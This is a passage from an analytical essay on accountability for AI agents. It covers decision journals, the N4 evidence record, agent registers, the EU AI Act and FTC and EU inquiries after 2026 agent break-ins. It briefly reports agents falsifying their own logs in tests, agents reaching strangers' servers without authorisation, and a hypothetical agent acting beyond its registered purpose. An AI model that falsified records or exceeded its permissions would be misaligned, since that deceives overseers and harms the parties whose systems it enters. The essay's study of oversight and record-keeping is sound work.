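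Voluntary standards can still influence whether an institution accepts an excuse. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a city that maintains its storm drains to handle a once-in-20-years storm. After a once-in-a-century flood, the city can defend itself better if other cities maintain their drains to the same standard. An agent's operator could likewise say that it followed recognised practice and the failure was exceptional. Cranefield and Oren leave open how software should represent best practice and how that practice should change after failures.

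### Proposals that would record more

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) names transparency, accountability and trustworthiness as the three pillars of its model. Transparency requires records of what an agent did. Accountability also requires a decision journal that records the reasoning and circumstances behind each choice. The agent should be able to state on request which data it consulted, what constraints it considered and how confident it was.

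In one example, an agent orders food for a customer with a wheat or soy allergy, who then falls seriously ill. The customer may have described the allergy ambiguously, the agent may have failed to pass it on, the language model may have left it out of a summary, or a restaurant worker may not have checked the order. A journal at each step would let an investigator determine which of these happened. Under the October version of the framework, the journal should include reasoning traces, policy conditions, input sources, the resulting actions, and any human approval or override.

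Both papers illustrate the model with an email agent, an example that the October paper says is not an empirical evaluation. The records they print show the agent drafting an email, asking for approval and receiving an instruction to change the event date to 31 October. The only reason in the records is why the software requested approval at that point. They don't explain why the agent had chosen the earlier date. The January paper includes modules for decision journals in its wish list of tools for industry to build.

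The framework allows human involvement to decrease as an agent proves reliable, provided that a person approves and documents each increase in autonomy. As human involvement decreases, the journal becomes more important because there are fewer human decisions to explain what happened. The framework mostly covers recording reasons and obtaining approvals, so an institution that adopted it would still need a policy on which reasons justify a breach.

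*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) examines how much evidence different kinds of system produce without extra equipment. The paper takes a framework that Solozobov developed for fraud detection, called N4 after four earlier papers, and extends it to agents. It distinguishes proof that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets someone reconstruct a decision and judge whether it was adequate. Suppose a bank reviews payments with a risk score of 0.75 or more, and a payment that scored 0.72 turns out to be fraudulent. A log entry of "passed" proves that the bank followed its process, but to judge the decision, an investigator also needs the score, the threshold, the rules applied and the reasons for using that threshold with this type of payment.

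The N4 record has six parts: the context, the logic, the boundary between possible outcomes, indicators of the decision's quality, any override or escalation, and timing data that can expose tampering. Solozobov counts how many of these a system supplies by design:

| Type of system | Parts supplied by design |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 of 6 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 3 of 6 |
| Machine learning with human review | 1 of 6 |
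| Several agents built on foundation models | 0 of 6 |

Despite the score of zero, extra logging can recover part of the context and timing for such agents. Solozobov rates the logic and quality indicators as hidden inside the models, and the boundary and override record as unrecoverable no matter how much logging the designer adds. The score applies only to systems in which agents delegate freely to one another, not to a single agent with a few fixed tools.

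Solozobov's verdict on overrides seems too strong, because it rests on the lack of clear mandates when one agent delegates to another, and a designer can supply those. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes delegation contracts for this purpose, along with audit logs that run from an agent's reasoning to its actions. The accountability agreements of Baldoni and colleagues already specify which agent must answer to which. With a delegation contract, the hospital's agent could tell the licence-checking agent what it may decide alone, and a log could show when it exceeded that limit.

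Solozobov also points out that errors can go unnoticed even when the record is complete. A bank that wrongly blocks a payment usually hears from the customer, but a fraud that it lets through may be indistinguishable from an honest payment. A wrongful suspension of welfare benefits can also go unnoticed if the recipient has no practical way to appeal. A right to an explanation can therefore inform the institution as well as the person who uses it, since the resulting complaints expose errors that the logs do not.

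The agent register in *Who Can Say No?* addresses a simpler failure, in which nobody remembers why an agent is running. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an agent stores its instructions but not their purpose, and may go on following them after the person who gave them has left. They cite a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved, though they treat the figure as rough because a seller of control tools commissioned it. Their register would give every agent four things:

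- a named owner
- a one-line purpose that the owner has written
- no more permissions than that purpose requires
- an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it

A separate system would record what the agent did, because agents can falsify their own logs, as some did in OpenAI's tests in 2026.

The purpose explains why the hospital has the agent, not why the agent took a particular action, but an institution can still compare the agent's justification with it. If the hospital had registered its agent "to shortlist nurses for human review", the agent could hardly cite that purpose to justify clearing the backlog alone.

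Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a record of each consequential decision people make, such as the decision to let the agent run. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who made the decision, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. The written answer to any warning comes close to a recorded reason for an exception.

The table compares the Act's provisions with these proposals.

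| Framework | Log of acts | Record of reasons | Who answers | To whom | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Yes, if high-risk | No | Provider and deployer | Supervising authorities | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No separate log | No, but the provider must investigate | Mainly the provider | National authority or AI Office | Correction, recall |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | Main elements of the decision, on request | Deployer | The person affected | Not specified in the article |
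| Three pillars, Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in a decision journal | People and agents, each for their part | Operators and auditors | Correction |
| N4, Solozobov | Yes | Context and logic, where recoverable | Left to other rules | Auditors | Left to other rules |
| Agent register, Rosenbacke and colleagues | Yes, by a separate system | The agent's purpose | A named owner | An independent supervisor, with a public summary | Review, correction, sanction |

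Nobody has yet tested the three proposals in use. Solozobov based the ratings on argument and expects the proposed extensions to suffice for agents, but leaves that for others to test. Rosenbacke and colleagues coded fifty older arrangements, such as bank supervision and aircraft checklists, against their questions. This shows that people have long used similar rules, but not how well a register of AI agents would work.

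### Who gives the account

The Act places every accountability duty on a company, public body or person. Chopra and Singh take the same position on theoretical grounds, and Rosenbacke and colleagues give a practical argument for it. They define control as resting with a person who can stop a system and "who has something to lose by not doing so". Software has no career, savings or liberty to lose. If an institution could blame the agent, the people who deployed it might escape the consequences of their decisions.

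Cranefield and Oren want agents that can give and demand accounts and improve as a result, but their approach still allows people to be held accountable. In their earthquake scenario, a human operator questions the robots, and a human supervisor then questions the operator about postponed maintenance.

The two views are compatible if an organisation separates giving the account from bearing the consequences. Cranefield and Oren mention a management tool that makes a similar separation, the RACI chart, which lists who is responsible for an activity, accountable for it, consulted and informed. Several parties may be responsible, meaning they do the work, but only one person is accountable and has the authority to say yes or no. The hospital could list its agent as responsible for screening and its head of nursing as accountable.

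When the applicant complained, the agent could supply the time of the rejection, the error message from the approval page and its stated reason. The head of nursing would check these, answer the applicant and decide whether to reopen the application. If the agent's explanation turned out to be false, she would be accountable for having passed it on. The applicant would need her because the agent could not offer a remedy, and she would need the agent's account to understand the decision she was taking responsibility for.

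A conflict remains over agents that judge. Cranefield and Oren want an account-taking agent to decide whether to begin an inquiry, pass judgement and select remedies. In their example, a taxi driver estimates that the trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes. Nobody can reasonably complain if it takes 25, but if the taxi is half an hour late and the passenger misses an expensive flight, an inquiry may be worth the effort. Software could weigh many such cases with little effort, and Cranefield and Oren suggest that language models might advise on them, if researchers can reduce the models' tendency to invent facts.

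But a judgement is itself a consequential act, and the driver who loses money because of it needs someone to appeal to. Rosenbacke and colleagues would presumably require a named owner for the judging agent too. That would settle most of the conflict for small, reversible penalties, which the agent could impose under a policy the owner had approved. For larger penalties, the agent would advise and the owner would have to decide.

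Cranefield and Oren present a research agenda rather than a working system. They propose a testbed, such as a simulation of the earthquake mission, where researchers could check whether an agent's account soundly explains its actions. Until such tests exist, a company that let its agent answer complaints unsupervised would be taking a considerable risk.

### What authorities have asked since the 2026 incidents

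Regulators investigating the break-ins by AI agents have questioned the developers. In mid-October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The inquiry began in the summer and concerns possible violations of consumer protection law, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026), it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month, and people at other AI companies received similar demands.

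The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can ask whether a company's statements about safety misled customers. A model's reasons for entering a stranger's server matter to that question mainly as evidence of whether the company described the model accurately.

The European Commission's questions are more technical. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly before the end of the month.

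The postponement of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules does not affect its separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable of these models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

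The companies may have a defence, as some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to the tests. Article 2 exempts testing before a model or system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is debatable how that applies to a test that the developer meant to be a simulation but that reached real companies by mistake. The argument is also weaker for any model that was already on sale.

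Investigators will also have to establish when each company knew enough to report. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If a reporting duty begins when a company becomes aware of an incident, whether a report was late could depend on which of those dates counts as awareness.

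The Commission's most useful power for investigating the models' reasons may be Article 92, which lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It could then choose which facts to change in a rerun, instead of relying on the comparisons Anthropic chose to publish. That would work only if the developers had kept the transcripts and the model versions involved.
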